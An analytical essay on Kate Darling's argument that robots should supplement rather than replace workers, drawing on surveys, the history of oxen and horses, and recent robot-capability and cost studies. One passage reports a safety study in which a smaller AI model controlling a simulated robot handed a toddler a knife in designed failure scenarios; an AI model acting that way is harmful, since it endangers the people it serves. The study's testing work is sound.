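# Kate Darling's argument that robots should supplement workers, not replace them

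## Darling's argument and the influence of science fiction

Kate Darling, who researches robots and society, trained in law and economics and became interested in robots as a graduate student. She arrived at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2011. At its Media Lab she worked on human-robot interaction, robot ethics and intellectual property, as Corbyn notes in *AI ethicist Kate Darling*. She now leads a team on robotics, ethics and society at the Robotics and AI Institute. In *The New Breed* (2021, paperback 2022), Darling argues that people misjudge what robots are for because they compare them with humans, and that animals make a better comparison. The book begins with work, then covers weapons, companionship and robot rights.

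Darling criticizes the replacement framing, the assumption that robots are substitutes for people and will take over human jobs one for one. She wants robots to be supplements instead. She uses "supplement" to mean a machine or animal that adds abilities people lack, rather than one that copies the abilities they have.

### Robots, tasks and jobs

Darling declines to define "robot" strictly. She and Camille François, an expert on digital rights, once asked a group of fairly tech-savvy colleagues which of their household devices were robots, and the group struggled. A dishwasher and a desktop computer both perform tasks on their own, yet people hesitated to count either. Some roboticists use the formula "sense, think, act", which covers machines that perceive their surroundings, decide for themselves and then act physically. A smartphone arguably qualifies, since it has sensors, makes decisions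 and vibrates or lights up, but many roboticists still don't call it a robot. Darling concludes that the meaning varies with the field and the speaker. Most of her book concerns machines with bodies, though she thinks much of it applies to artificial intelligence (AI) in general. This loose usage makes survey evidence harder to interpret, because some surveys use the word "robots" and others "AI", and respondents may have quite different fears in mind.

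Fiction favors humanoids, which are robots with a roughly human shape, usually including two arms, a torso and a head.

In labor economics, a task is one piece of work, and a job is the bundle of tasks that one worker does. A machine can take over one task and leave the rest of the job to the worker, so the number of automated tasks does not show how many jobs were lost. Economists call a machine a substitute for workers if it lowers the demand for their labor, and a complement if it raises that demand. Darling's similar term, "supplement", describes what the machine can do rather than how it affects demand for workers. A robot that detects cracks no human inspector could see would be a supplement in her sense, but it would also be a substitute in the economists' sense if the pipeline company then employed fewer inspectors.

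### The argument

Darling doesn't number her premises, but the case comes down to four of them and a conclusion:

1. The common picture of robots comes from fiction about artificial humans.
2. Working animals show another way to use agents that sense and decide for themselves. People took up oxen, horses and honeyguides (birds that lead people to beehives) for skills people did not have.
3. The skills of robots differ from those of humans, much as the skills of animals do.
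4. Whether robots replace workers is a choice, which people make when they design, buy and regulate machines.

So people should design and use robots as supplements.

That conclusion is a recommendation, but it is easy to confuse with a forecast. Macmillan's description of *The New Breed* does predict that robots are "likely to supplement—rather than replace" human skills and relationships. Darling's own wording is more careful. In her first chapter she writes that technology "can and should be a supplement to our own abilities", which is a claim about what is possible and desirable, not a prediction. In her introduction she makes the same kind of claim when she denies that robots need to replace jobs one for one. She leans toward the forecast in places, as when she calls the fear of losing work "exaggerated" or writes that people underestimate their advantages over machines. According to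 Duke Sanford, Duke University's public policy school, she objected in a later lecture to the assumption that robots "will or should replace people", which includes both a forecast and a recommendation.

Different evidence bears on Darling's forecast and her recommendation. If robots caused mass layoffs, the forecast would be wrong, but the recommendation would stand and might seem more urgent. The forecast is also in slight tension with the premise about choice. If the outcome is open, predicting that robots will supplement workers means predicting that the people who build and buy robots will choose to use them that way, and the comparison with animals doesn't show that they will.

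### False determinism

Darling blames the comparison between robots and humans for problems such as confusion about what machines can do, odd puzzles over who is responsible when they cause harm, and panic about people's attachment to them. But her main objection is that the comparison "gives rise to a false determinism", the mistaken belief that technology must replace people, whatever anyone decides.

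The reasoning is roughly that people who picture a robot as an artificial person will expect robotics to end in a machine that does everything a worker does. They will feel sure that employers will prefer this machine, because it never tires or complains, and will ask only when it will replace workers. Darling noticed that public discussion had shifted from whether robots will replace people to how soon. People who ask only about timing no longer ask what else the machines could be for, or what rules and institutions might surround them.

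Darling disputes that robots will inevitably replace workers, but her objection doesn't address how likely this is. A person can agree that nothing forces companies to replace workers and still expect them to do it because it is profitable. Someone could also conclude that replacement is inevitable from wages and machine prices alone, without thinking of robots as humanlike. So even if Darling is right that science fiction encourages this belief, correcting the humanlike picture of robots might not change it.

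### Her evidence that the picture comes from fiction

The book opens in Ingolstadt, the Bavarian town where Mary Shelley set much of *Frankenstein* (1818) and where the carmaker Audi has its headquarters. Darling went there in 2017 for a meeting on AI and the future of work. Shelley's student builds an intelligent being that turns against him, and the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov later named the public's hostility to robots "the Frankenstein complex". Karel Čapek coined the word "robot" in 1920, from the Czech *robota* (forced labor), for his play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*). His robots are artificial people who work in factories and eventually rise up against their makers.

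*R.U.R.* supports Darling's premise better than *Frankenstein* does, because Čapek's robots exist to do human work, while Shelley's creature is frightening but doesn't threaten anyone's job. Darling adds that people soon used the word "robot" for many technologies that took over from humans, including gyrocompasses and vending machines, so the word has been associated with replacement nearly from the start.

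Darling cites present-day headlines such as "Will Robots Steal Your Job?", along with a study and a survey. The study, from the University of Oxford in 2013, predicted that almost half of US employment was at high risk from robots and AI within ten to twenty years. The usual figure is 47%, which *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) credits to Frey and Osborne. In the survey, conducted by the Pew Research Center in 2017, 77% of Americans thought that robots and AI would be able to do many of the jobs people do now within their lifetime.

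These numbers are good evidence that the expectation is common, but much weaker evidence that it comes from fiction. Pew's result covers what people think machines will be able to do, not where they got the idea. The Oxford estimate came from a university and reached the public through the press. Darling describes a driver near Baltimore, close to retirement, who feared for her grandchildren because she had heard on the news that robots would replace all human work. *The Terminator* may have made people more receptive to that worry, but its immediate source was journalism about a forecast.

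The contrast between Japan and the West is potentially stronger evidence, since it compares cultures with different stories. Theaters in both put on Čapek's play, but Darling says Western audiences took up its dark message while Japanese popular culture favored friendlier machines, such as the cartoon hero Astro Boy. If attitudes followed the stories, that would support her premise. But she also reports that Japan came to see robots as a source of growth in the 1960s, and that their role in its economic revival inspired their positive image. By this account, good experience with robots at work shaped Japanese culture at least as much as the culture shaped attitudes to robots.

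The contrast between Japanese and Western attitudes toward robots may also be smaller than is often assumed. In *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) gave 467 people from seven countries a 14-item questionnaire on negative attitudes toward robots, scored from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more negative views. The Americans averaged 1.49 on interacting with robots, the Japanese 1.75 and the Germans 2.10. The Americans were the most positive group, although their difference from the Japanese was not statistically significant. The Japanese were significantly less negative than the Germans about interacting with robots and about robots' influence on society, which fits Darling's account, but they were the most negative of all seven groups about robots and emotions.

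These figures support only limited conclusions. About half the participants came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and most of the rest came from universities. Only 59 were American. The questionnaire also concerned robots that communicate with people in daily life, so a person could score as very positive and still fear losing a job to a machine. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that people in Japan love robots and people in the West fear them.

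### What surveys find about the fear

*Fear of robots at work* (Dekker, Salomons and van der Waal, 2017) analyzed a 2012 Eurobarometer survey of 11,206 people in 20 European countries. People were more fearful of robots at work if robots were more likely to harm their economic position and, to some extent, if they lived in countries with worse economic conditions or weaker protection for employees. *Fear of Robots and Life Satisfaction* reports, from the same results, that people with better occupations, more years of schooling or experience using a robot at work were less fearful.

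Fiction alone can't easily explain this pattern. A machinist and a lawyer in the same country have access to much the same films, so if films were the main source of their fears, those fears should be more alike. The finding about people who had used robots is more ambiguous. Darling could say that experience with real robots replaces the ideas people get from fiction, but it might equally be that people who work alongside robots are the ones whose jobs survived the robots' arrival. Fiction could still create a general level of unease, while self-interest makes some people more afraid than others.

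Studies that test fiction's influence directly have found different effects. Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, surveyed 379 older adults, with an average age of 66, and found that those who recalled more film robots were less anxious about robots, the reverse of what the Frankenstein complex would suggest. According to *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, Penn State's own account of the study, this held even when the robots they remembered were threatening. However, participants could list at most three films and all of them listed at least one, so the study compares people who remembered one film with people who remembered two or three, and has no comparison group who remembered none. People who like robots may also remember more of them, and the anxiety measured was about using a robot, which for this age group mostly meant help at home.

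*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) was better designed to separate cause from coincidence. The researchers interviewed a representative sample of 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. How often people watched science fiction did not, by itself, predict their support for AI or any change in it. More viewing went with a less favorable shift among people who talked a lot about technology, but with a more favorable one among those who followed technology news closely. When asked what first came to mind about AI, 554 people mentioned robots, 203 named something from science fiction, and only 38 mentioned job losses.

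However, in *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, Bo, Marof and Zaremohzzabieh (2025) reviewed nine studies and concluded that hostile portrayals damage public attitudes to AI.

Comparisons between heavy and light viewers can miss influences that reach both groups, which may explain some of this disagreement. If a whole culture shares one picture of robots, people who never watch the films will hold it too, and the amount of viewing will predict very little. Vicsek and Pinter's (2026) interviews with 60 students in Budapest, reported in *Envisioning AI futures*, suggest that something like this happens. None of the students were in technical fields, and half were interviewed in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. Fifty brought up science fiction unprompted. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Most could describe a terrible future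 with robots in vivid detail but struggled to describe a good one at any length.

This study is probably the best evidence for Darling's premise, but it also shows the premise's limits. Vicsek and Pinter asked students separately what they could imagine and what they thought would happen. Fiction strongly shaped what the students imagined but had less influence on what they expected, since most treated the films as exaggerations with some truth in them. In the later interviews, after many students had used ChatGPT, they relied less on films and talked more about nearer problems, including the loss of jobs. This doesn't fit well with the view that fiction produces worry about work. The sample is small and young, and the interviews don't show how common these responses are elsewhere.

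Two recent American surveys also found more concern about jobs than about the robots of science fiction. For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), researchers asked 330 people, representative of the US population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics, to describe their fears about AI. Reduced employment came up 144 times, AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times and AI gaining consciousness 19 times. Most of the stories Darling cites are about rebellious machines, but only a minority of people raised that fear in their own words. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), which surveyed about 1,236 Americans, named the fears in its questions and found a small difference. On a seven-point scale, average concern was 4.56 for threats to jobs and 4.42 for robots becoming sentient. People seem quite ready to worry about fictional robots when someone mentions them, but they think of jobs more often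 without prompting.

My reading of all this would be too strong if it ruled fiction out.

People very likely get their image of robots from fiction. The evidence that fiction also makes them fear unemployment is weak, and their economic position explains at least part of that fear.

### Why the source of a fear does not settle whether it is correct

Even if Darling were entirely right about fiction, and everyone who expects robots to take their job got the idea from Čapek, the expectation could still be true. Philosophers call rejecting a belief because of its origin the genetic fallacy. Whether a robot takes over a warehouse job depends on what the robot can do, what it costs and what the employer wants, none of which depends on where the worker's expectation came from.

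Playwrights choose plots for their drama, so a plot is poor evidence about the labor market. Someone whose only reason for expecting mass replacement is a film should therefore become less confident, but has no new reason to expect the opposite. Anyone who also has the Oxford estimate to go on, or has watched a factory cut its staff, still has those reasons to expect replacement. Vicsek and Pinter point to the opposite risk that people may dismiss real problems with AI because the problems resemble a film.

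The premise about science fiction therefore plays a limited role in Darling's argument. It offers an explanation of why people overlook robots that supplement workers, and it gives them a reason to reconsider. It can't show that such robots are feasible, better for workers, or likely. Even if fear of robots didn't come from novels and films at all, it might still be wise to build machines that do what people cannot. Support for that recommendation has to come from what Darling says about animals, skills and choice.

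## Working animals as a comparison for robots

Darling compares robots to working animals instead of artificial humans. Her first example is the honeyguide, a wild bird and one of the few that can digest wax. It is far better than people at finding beehives, which are often high in the trees, but it can't open them. In the savannas of southern Africa, it gets the attention of Yao villagers and leads them to a hive. They open the hive and harvest the honey, and the bird eats the exposed comb and the grubs. The partnership goes back to at least the 1500s, and some zoologists think it is closer to 1.9 million years old.

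Her other cases are mostly animals that people have domesticated or trained. Oxen pull the plow, while the farmer steers, sows and harvests. Horses let people travel faster and farther, but the rider decides where to go. Carrier pigeons deliver messages that people still have to write and read.

Darling discusses dolphins in the most detail, in her *WIRED* essay *Robots are animals, not humans* (2021). They can use echolocation to tell an air gun pellet from a kernel of corn about 15 meters away. The US Navy uses them to find mines, as it did in the Persian Gulf during the Gulf Wars, but people still train them, choose the waters to search and deal with what they find. In 2012 the Navy announced that it would wind down part of the program and phase in robots by 2017. According to the essay, it had not done so by 2021, despite investing more than $90 million, and still kept roughly 70 dolphins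 and 30 sea lions.

These examples don't all support Darling's argument equally well. No human diver has a dolphin's sonar, so the dolphin is clearly a supplement. An ox is much stronger than a farmer, but farmers were already tilling the ground with hoes before they had oxen. Human messengers also carried letters before pigeons did.

### What animals and robots share

Darling compares robots to animals because both can sense their surroundings, make their own decisions, act on the world and learn. Both also perceive the world differently from people, so their mistakes and talents can seem strange.

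Darling acknowledges that animals and robots differ. Animals are alive and can feel, whereas a robot suffers no more than a kitchen blender does. A dog can learn to fetch a ball but not to vacuum a floor, yet animals handle unexpected situations more easily than any machine. She also told Science Friday in *Why Oxen Were The Original Robots* (2021) that nobody can dictate an email to an animal, and that many animals are better than most robots at staying on their feet.

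Darling calls the comparison a "thought exercise", meant to help people imagine a different kind of agent from the artificial human. She agrees that robots aren't really like animals, so pointing this out is no objection. But she also makes a historical claim, which could be false. She writes in her introduction that people have supplemented, not replaced, their own skills and relationships by using animals, and in *WIRED* that animals "haven't replaced people".

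### Plow oxen and the people who had none

Working animals saved human labor, sometimes a great deal of it. Bogaard, Fochesato and Bowles, in *The Farming-Inequality Nexus*, studied what this meant for early farmers. They compared wealth inequality at 39 sites in western Asia and Europe, spanning about nine thousand years, using evidence such as house sizes and grave goods. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from zero, where all households are equally wealthy, to one, where a single household owns everything. They also worked out how people had farmed, partly from the remains of crops and weeds.

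Some communities kept small, intensively worked gardens. Labor was the scarce resource there, so an extra worker added a lot to the harvest. Others farmed large fields, often with specialized plow oxen, and there extra land added more. An ox team could prepare as much ground as 2 to 15 people with hoes, depending on the soil, the terrain and above all the quality of the animals. The University of Oxford's *Roots of inequality traced back to Neolithic ox-drawn plows* gives a figure toward the top of that range, saying that one farmer with an ox team could cultivate at least ten times as much land as a hoe farmer.

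The gains went to people who already had land. In the model that Bogaard and colleagues propose, a team of oxen costs the same to keep each year whatever the size of the farm, but it adds more to the harvest when there is more land to plow, so oxen are worth keeping only above a certain acreage. A farmer with that much land and a team can get more out of an extra field than a neighbor with a hoe can, so the neighbor may be willing to sell the field. (Some ox owners may simply have taken the land.) As more wealthy farmers do this, land becomes scarce and labor abundant. Those who gave up their land become tenants, sharecroppers, employees or unfree laborers, with little power to bargain.

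The evidence for this is uneven. Sites where land was scarce were significantly more unequal, and this held when the researchers compared only sites from the same 1,300 years. The researchers call their account of how one kind of farming turned into the other "a conjecture", although it fits what anthropologists have seen among more recent farmers who worked with oxen.

Bowles makes the same comparison as Darling, calling ox-drawn plows "the robots of the late Neolithic", but he uses it as a warning. He thinks the plows widened the gap between the people who owned them and the people whose work they displaced.

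Darling has a fair reply. She never says that animals left society undisturbed, and the *WIRED* essay itself notes that owning cattle created new disparities of wealth. The ox also didn't replace farmers one for one, because it took over only the preparation of the soil, and the large estates still needed many hands at harvest. But an ox that complemented its owner's labor, in economists' terms, could still substitute for his neighbor's. The remaining harvest work would have done little to console a family that had lost its field and now harvested someone else's barley.

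Later work suggests that oxen alone didn't determine how unequal societies became. Bowles and Fochesato argue that the plow set off the rise in inequality, but that it took early states and a cultural shift toward individualism to make it last, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *How a 5000-year-old technology, politics and culture led to modern wealth inequality*. A larger study led by Bogaard drew on some 47,000 ancient houses. The University of Oxford's *New analysis of archaeological data reveals how agriculture and governance have shaped wealth inequality* says that Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus basin farmed land intensively but avoided extreme inequality because of how they governed themselves. These findings support Darling's case against false determinism, but give much less support to the idea that working animals are a reassuring precedent.

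### Horses and the engine

Horses raise a different problem, because machines eventually replaced them. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, 2015). Farms alone had more than 25 million in 1920, close to the peak, but only about 4.1 million by 1954 (Southeast AgNet, 2026). By 1960 the whole country had about three million horses.

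The economist Wassily Leontief thought machines might displace workers as they had displaced horses. In his chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he argued that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, and that human labor would lose its importance in production. Accepting lower wages would only delay this, much as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the replacement of horses by tractors. Darling instead compares robots to oxen and workers to farmers.

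His version is uncomfortable because horses did well for so long. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how the railway between Liverpool and Manchester cut the number of daily coaches from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. Yet horse employment in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because trains brought in far more goods and passengers that needed carrying the last few miles. Anyone reasoning from experience in 1900 would have concluded that horses and machines were complements.

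Tractors seemed at first to supplement horses rather than replace them. The early ones were heavy and crude, and farmers used them mainly for hard jobs such as plowing and threshing. In *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, Olmstead and Rhode describe a long intermediate stage in which farms used both horses and tractors. Even a 1915 tractor sales booklet assured farmers that they would always have to keep some horses for the light jobs. After manufacturers introduced general-purpose tractors in the 1920s and rubber tires in the 1930s, tractors took over the light jobs as well.

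Economists often answer such worries with comparative advantage, the principle that even a worker who is worse at everything is still relatively better at something. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses invented numbers to show why this didn't keep horses employed. Suppose a horse can plow 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight, and a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plow an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in plowing. If the horse plows one acre, the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles. But the farmer gains from this only if those 10 ton-miles earn more than the horse costs to feed and look after. Once they earn less, the farmer does better without the horse, even though it still has the comparative advantage in plowing.

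Brynjolfsson and McAfee take Leontief's comparison seriously but think he missed important differences. People can own capital, vote and revolt. They also want some things specifically from other people, such as good teaching, coaching or hospitality. Leontief had already noted some of these differences in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), where he wrote that "human beings are not horses", since they can reason and vote. He wanted them to vote for shorter working hours and income support.

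Property and votes mostly protect people's incomes, though, and a person can have an income without a job. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's own model is Alaska, which pays residents a share of its oil revenue. The payment was $1,884 in 2014, far less than a year's wages. Ownership of capital is also very uneven. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite an estimate that the richest one percent held 48% of the world's wealth that year. If robots replaced most workers, then, as with the oxen, the people who owned the robots would mostly not be the people who had lost their jobs.

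The stronger reply is that people can learn new work. Steckel and White report that the number of people working on American farms fell from 13 million in 1910 to about 6 million a century later, while the population more than tripled. Yet the country did not end up with permanent mass unemployment. Contrary to Leontief's fears, unemployment has generally stayed far below its 1982 high. *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016), a *New York Times* column, reported that most economists still rejected his analogy, although their consensus was starting to weaken.

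But learning only helps if people can still learn to do things that machines can't do as cheaply. The economist Brad DeLong points out in *What would "peak human" look like?* that every earlier machine, from the potter's wheel to the jet engine, needed a human brain to control it. Those machines took over the work of muscles and made brains more valuable. He worries about machines that substitute for the brain as well. In 2015 Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought machines were unlikely to take over from human labor within the next decade, partly because people were more dexterous and had more common sense, and that decade has now passed.

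The history of the horse shows that a long period of working alongside machines is weak evidence that the arrangement will last. This counts against Darling's argument where she leans toward predicting that robots will supplement people, though it doesn't prove that workers will be replaced.

### Firms choose what robots can do

An ox has fairly fixed abilities. Darling notes that people changed animals' entire genetic lineages by breeding them for work, but breeding never produced an ox that could sow a field or sell the grain. A farmer who bought an ox got a helper that couldn't do the rest of his job, whether or not he wanted something more capable.

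Unlike working animals, robots can be designed to do the same work as a company's employees. Their makers decide which abilities to aim for, and can copy an improvement from one machine to thousands. Their customers are often firms that will compare the price of a robot with the cost of a worker. Darling makes a related point, according to a *New Scientist* review by the critic Simon Ings that is quoted among the praise in the paperback of *The New Breed*. Ings reports her warning that people design robots, unlike animals, and could use them to exploit our better nature. The warning seems to be about our attachment to robots, but it applies at least as well to work.

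The *WIRED* essay describes a case where robots replaced people and Darling approves. Camel owners in Qatar used to race with child jockeys, some of them trafficked from the age of three. In the mid-2000s Qatar outlawed human riders and invested in small robots that sit on the camel, with a remote-controlled whip and a speaker for the trainer's voice. The robots were designed to replace the jockeys, and they did. Darling argues that replacement isn't always bad, and she is clearly right here. But the example also shows that engineers can sometimes build a replacement when people want one and the task is narrow enough.

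Her best answer is that if makers can choose a robot's abilities, they can choose ones that people lack. She gives the example of patent offices in Japan and the United States, which were exploring AI that searches for documents an examiner would otherwise miss. The offices had asked how technology could help their staff do better work, rather than whether it could replace them. She doesn't assume that most organizations will do the same. She told Science Friday that the "true danger" is that today's politicians and corporations are making these choices, within an economic system that doesn't always serve the public.

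That answer supports her recommendation, but it relies on how robots differ from animals. The history of working animals disproves a narrower claim, that any agent able to sense and decide for itself must end up replacing people. Oxen did both for thousands of years without replacing farmers. This history doesn't show how likely robots are to follow the same pattern. Farmers stayed in work partly because oxen could do so little else, and many roboticists are trying to build machines that can do more.

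## How robot skills differ from human skills

Darling's third premise is that robots, like animals, are good at different things from people. In *Will robots take over?*, Darling (2020) writes that machines do arithmetic better than people, win at chess, lift heavy metal beams, detect explosives and sort medicines 24 hours a day. She adds that people understand context better and are better at conversation than a phone's voice assistant. Even her toddler was far better than robots at picking up random objects and balancing on two legs.

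### Factories, mines and bombs

Roboticists often say that robots should do the "dirty, dull and dangerous" jobs. The first industrial robot, Unimate, started one of these jobs in 1961, lifting hot metal castings out of a machine at a General Motors plant in New Jersey. When Darling toured Audi's factory in 2017, she saw large robot arms in cages, working on metal parts amid sparks. The visitors hardly looked at the human workers, who were doing a different job on the car bodies in another part of the room.

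Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wanted robots to do most of the assembly of the Model 3, but production fell behind. In April 2018 he admitted that excessive automation had been a mistake and wrote that "humans are underrated". Darling told InsideHook that Musk failed because the skills of people and robots are so different. A person can pick up a screw that falls on the factory floor, but a robot can't.

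In a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Darling described mine workers who used to do unsafe jobs and now control autonomous trucks from air-conditioned rooms. Rio Tinto runs its iron ore mines in Western Australia this way, with staff in Perth supervising driverless trucks more than a thousand kilometers away. Darling called the remote job much better but added that the mines now employ fewer people.

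The companies moved some of the work to control rooms and eliminated the rest. An ordinary truck needs a driver in the cab whenever it runs, but one person in a control room can watch several trucks that mostly drive themselves, so these trucks replace some drivers while supplementing the people who monitor them.

A bomb-disposal robot is a better example of a supplement. Its operator works from a safe distance but keeps the job, because the robot needs a person to steer it and decide what to do. If a robot could find and disarm bombs without help, its operator would be in much the same position as the truck drivers. That seemed far off in 2022. Fridman had just been to Ukraine, and he told Darling that people clearing land mines there had no use for robots. A robot can find a mine and blow it up, but that damages the land, and disarming mines takes experience with many unusual cases. Darling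 pointed out that animals help with this work too.

### Different methods and missing abilities

These examples support two easily confused claims, that machines work differently from people and that machines can't do what people do.

A machine can take over a person's job even if it does the work differently. A dishwasher cleans plates without hands or scrubbing. Darling is right that AI doesn't think like a person, but a company that needs parcels sorted has little reason to care how the sorter thinks. Some of the machine skills on her 2020 list were already paid work for people. Pharmacy staff sort medicines, for instance, so a machine that does it all night might help them or might take over part of their work.

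Robots can even do a task worse than people and still take it over. In a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, found that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. But a robot that is three times slower and works 20 hours a day does nearly seven hours' worth of human work, which is close to a full shift. (At ten times slower it does only two.)

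The difference in skills that Darling describes protects workers only where machines can't do a task or can't do it at a reasonable price, and both limits can change. In 2020 she wrote that a "quasi-human" machine might only be a matter of time and computing power, although nobody was close to building one. Her main reply was that people have no good reason to recreate abilities they already have, which repeats her recommendation rather than identifying a limit on what robots can do.

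### What machines can do now

Darling's remark about conversation is out of date. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Employers pay for persuasion, though it is only one part of conversation.

Physical skills have improved much less evenly. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain reviewed the evidence task by task, counting only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control. This excludes most industrial robots, which follow a script or a remote operator. They found that robots already deliver food in several cities, carry goods around warehouses and inspect remote infrastructure. Robots that handle or assemble objects were still at the laboratory stage for most tasks.

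Warehouse picking is the main exception. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, picks and stows items such as books, bottles and bags of Skittles at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems are more than 99% reliable. Darling's comparison with her toddler no longer holds in warehouses where the company can arrange everything around the robot and keep people out of the way.

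Darling's argument holds up better for tasks that involve handling objects. The best furniture-assembling robot that Rivière and Denain found could position one type of wooden plank, while a person drove in all the screws. Other robots have unlocked a door with a key or put earphones in their case, but have not been shown to manage a different lock or case. Rivière and Denain call the ability to cope with new objects and places "transfer", and consider its absence the main bottleneck.

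More recent results are better. Programs that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 helped to develop succeeded in 221 of 240 trials on a real two-armed robot, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026). The robot attempted eight tasks 30 times each, without help from the model while it worked. It still failed about once in every 13 attempts, far too often for most warehouses.

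Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, report that OpenAI's Astra, a general-purpose model, has beaten the best specialized robot models at manipulating objects. In their own experiments, however, five Claude models often misunderstood the surroundings of a simulated robot they controlled, though they had nearly always behaved well when given the same six everyday situations as text. One of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so this isn't an estimate of how often a real robot would do it, but it suggests that skill with language doesn't automatically carry over to controlling a robot.

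Driving shows how a human advantage over robots can shrink. In 2022 Darling used it as an example of what people do better, because a person can immediately tell a sunset from a traffic light and a self-driving car may not. She expected the problem to be solved eventually. Driving is now among the jobs most exposed to robots, according to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026).

### Anthropic's estimate of what robots can do

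Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, built a robot exposure index for the United States economy. According to the Korean news report *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), the researchers started with about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations and weighted each task by the time it takes up and the number of people who do it. They then asked whether today's robots could do each task, and in which of three settings: a space designed for robots, such as an assembly line; a fairly orderly space, such as a warehouse; or an unpredictable one, such as a street.

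Physical tasks make up 46% of working time. Robots can do 74% of them in at least one setting, which amounts to 34% of all working time. Anthropic says that robots need limited settings for most of these tasks, so the figure does not show how many jobs robots could take immediately. Packers and drivers are highly exposed, but nurses and general repair workers are not, because robots can do little of their work even under tightly controlled conditions.

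The researchers also estimated the annual cost of getting a robot to do as much work as a person. The Japanese writer 中村 (2026), in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, notes that they counted installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision as well as the purchase price. On this basis, robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks.

A robot with cameras and AI can weld, but a welder also moves large parts into position, climbs ladders and checks the finished work. Choi reports that automating all of this would cost about five times as much as the worker. Robots are much better suited to packing, where they can do 97% of the work.

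If robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3% a year, Anthropic projects that it will take 40 years for robots to become cost-competitive for 10% of working time. This estimate depends heavily on the 3% rate. Prices would fall by about 70% over those 40 years, but at 10% a year they would fall that far in about 12. The projection also assumes that wages and the content of jobs stay fixed, and Anthropic calculated faster scenarios as well. Even if robots were 20% cheaper, they would be competitive for only 0.8% of working time.

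All these figures are estimates. Anthropic used Claude to judge the tasks, the time they take, the robots' abilities and the costs, and sometimes inferred that a robot could do a task because robots had done something similar. Another index, *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026), covers 774 occupations and finds a similar pattern, with the highest exposure in physically demanding jobs that pay less and require less education. But it also used a language model for scoring, so the two results are less independent than they look. Removing any one of the index's 16 robot capabilities hardly changed the ranking of occupations, but removing everything to do with manipulation changed it a lot. This fits Rivière and Denain's finding that handling objects is the hard part for robots.

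The gap between 34% and 0.3% is probably the most important result for Darling's premise. In much physical work, workers are safe for now because robots are expensive or need special surroundings, and only partly because robots can't do the task. This protects workers less securely than a lack of ability would, because a manufacturer can lower the price without inventing a new skill, and an employer can rebuild the workplace.

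Her comparison also treats machines as one group, but robots and language models have different strengths. Anthropic estimates that about 80% of working time is exposed to one or the other. The rest is either highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots still lack. People still have abilities that machines don't, but fewer than a comparison with robots alone would suggest.

Anthropic also looked back over 50 years and found that wages and employment fell more in jobs that were more exposed to robots. This is evidence against assuming that workers do well wherever robots arrive, although trade or other machines could also explain the difference. Over the same period, robots became able each year to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that pace, it would take about 34 years for them to become able to do half of what is left.

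### The case for and against humanoids

Companies that build humanoids are trying to close the gap between robot and human skills. They argue that the world is built for human bodies, with stairs, narrow passages, door handles and tools that fit human hands, so a robot shaped like a person could work almost anywhere without changes to its surroundings. They also argue that people relate best to machines that resemble them.

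Darling answered both arguments on the Lex Fridman Podcast. People relate very well to R2-D2, the *Star Wars* robot that looks like a trash can on wheels, and like it more than the humanoid C-3PO. As for stairs, she thinks buildings should be accessible to wheelchairs anyway, and that it would be worthwhile to design places for all kinds of people and robots. Factories have already changed to suit other robots. She supports research on humanoids and accepts that they may make sense in submarines or spaceships, which are hard to rebuild. Otherwise she finds the shape boring and wonders why a robot shouldn't have three arms or roller skates.

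Fridman replied that changing a warehouse is expensive, and that a humanoid that could work in one would have many other uses. He also thought mass production could make humanoids much cheaper. If they cost the same as other robots, he said, it would make sense to put them in warehouses. Darling called this short-sighted but agreed that such a robot would currently sell. This is quite a large concession, because she worries about what companies will choose, and they often choose what works in the buildings they have.

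So far, the evidence from industry mostly supports Darling. Rivière and Denain conclude that a humanoid is rarely the best robot for industrial work. Staples Canada replaced the conveyors in its largest fulfillment center with robots, which shows that companies do sometimes rebuild. According to Palihapitiya (2026), in *Physical AI*, Travis Kalanick thinks humanoids suit small-scale tasks in human environments and that industry needs specialized machines. Kalanick has a commercial interest in this view because his company, Atoms, works on industrial AI. However, the Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims they are 99% reliable and as fast as people.

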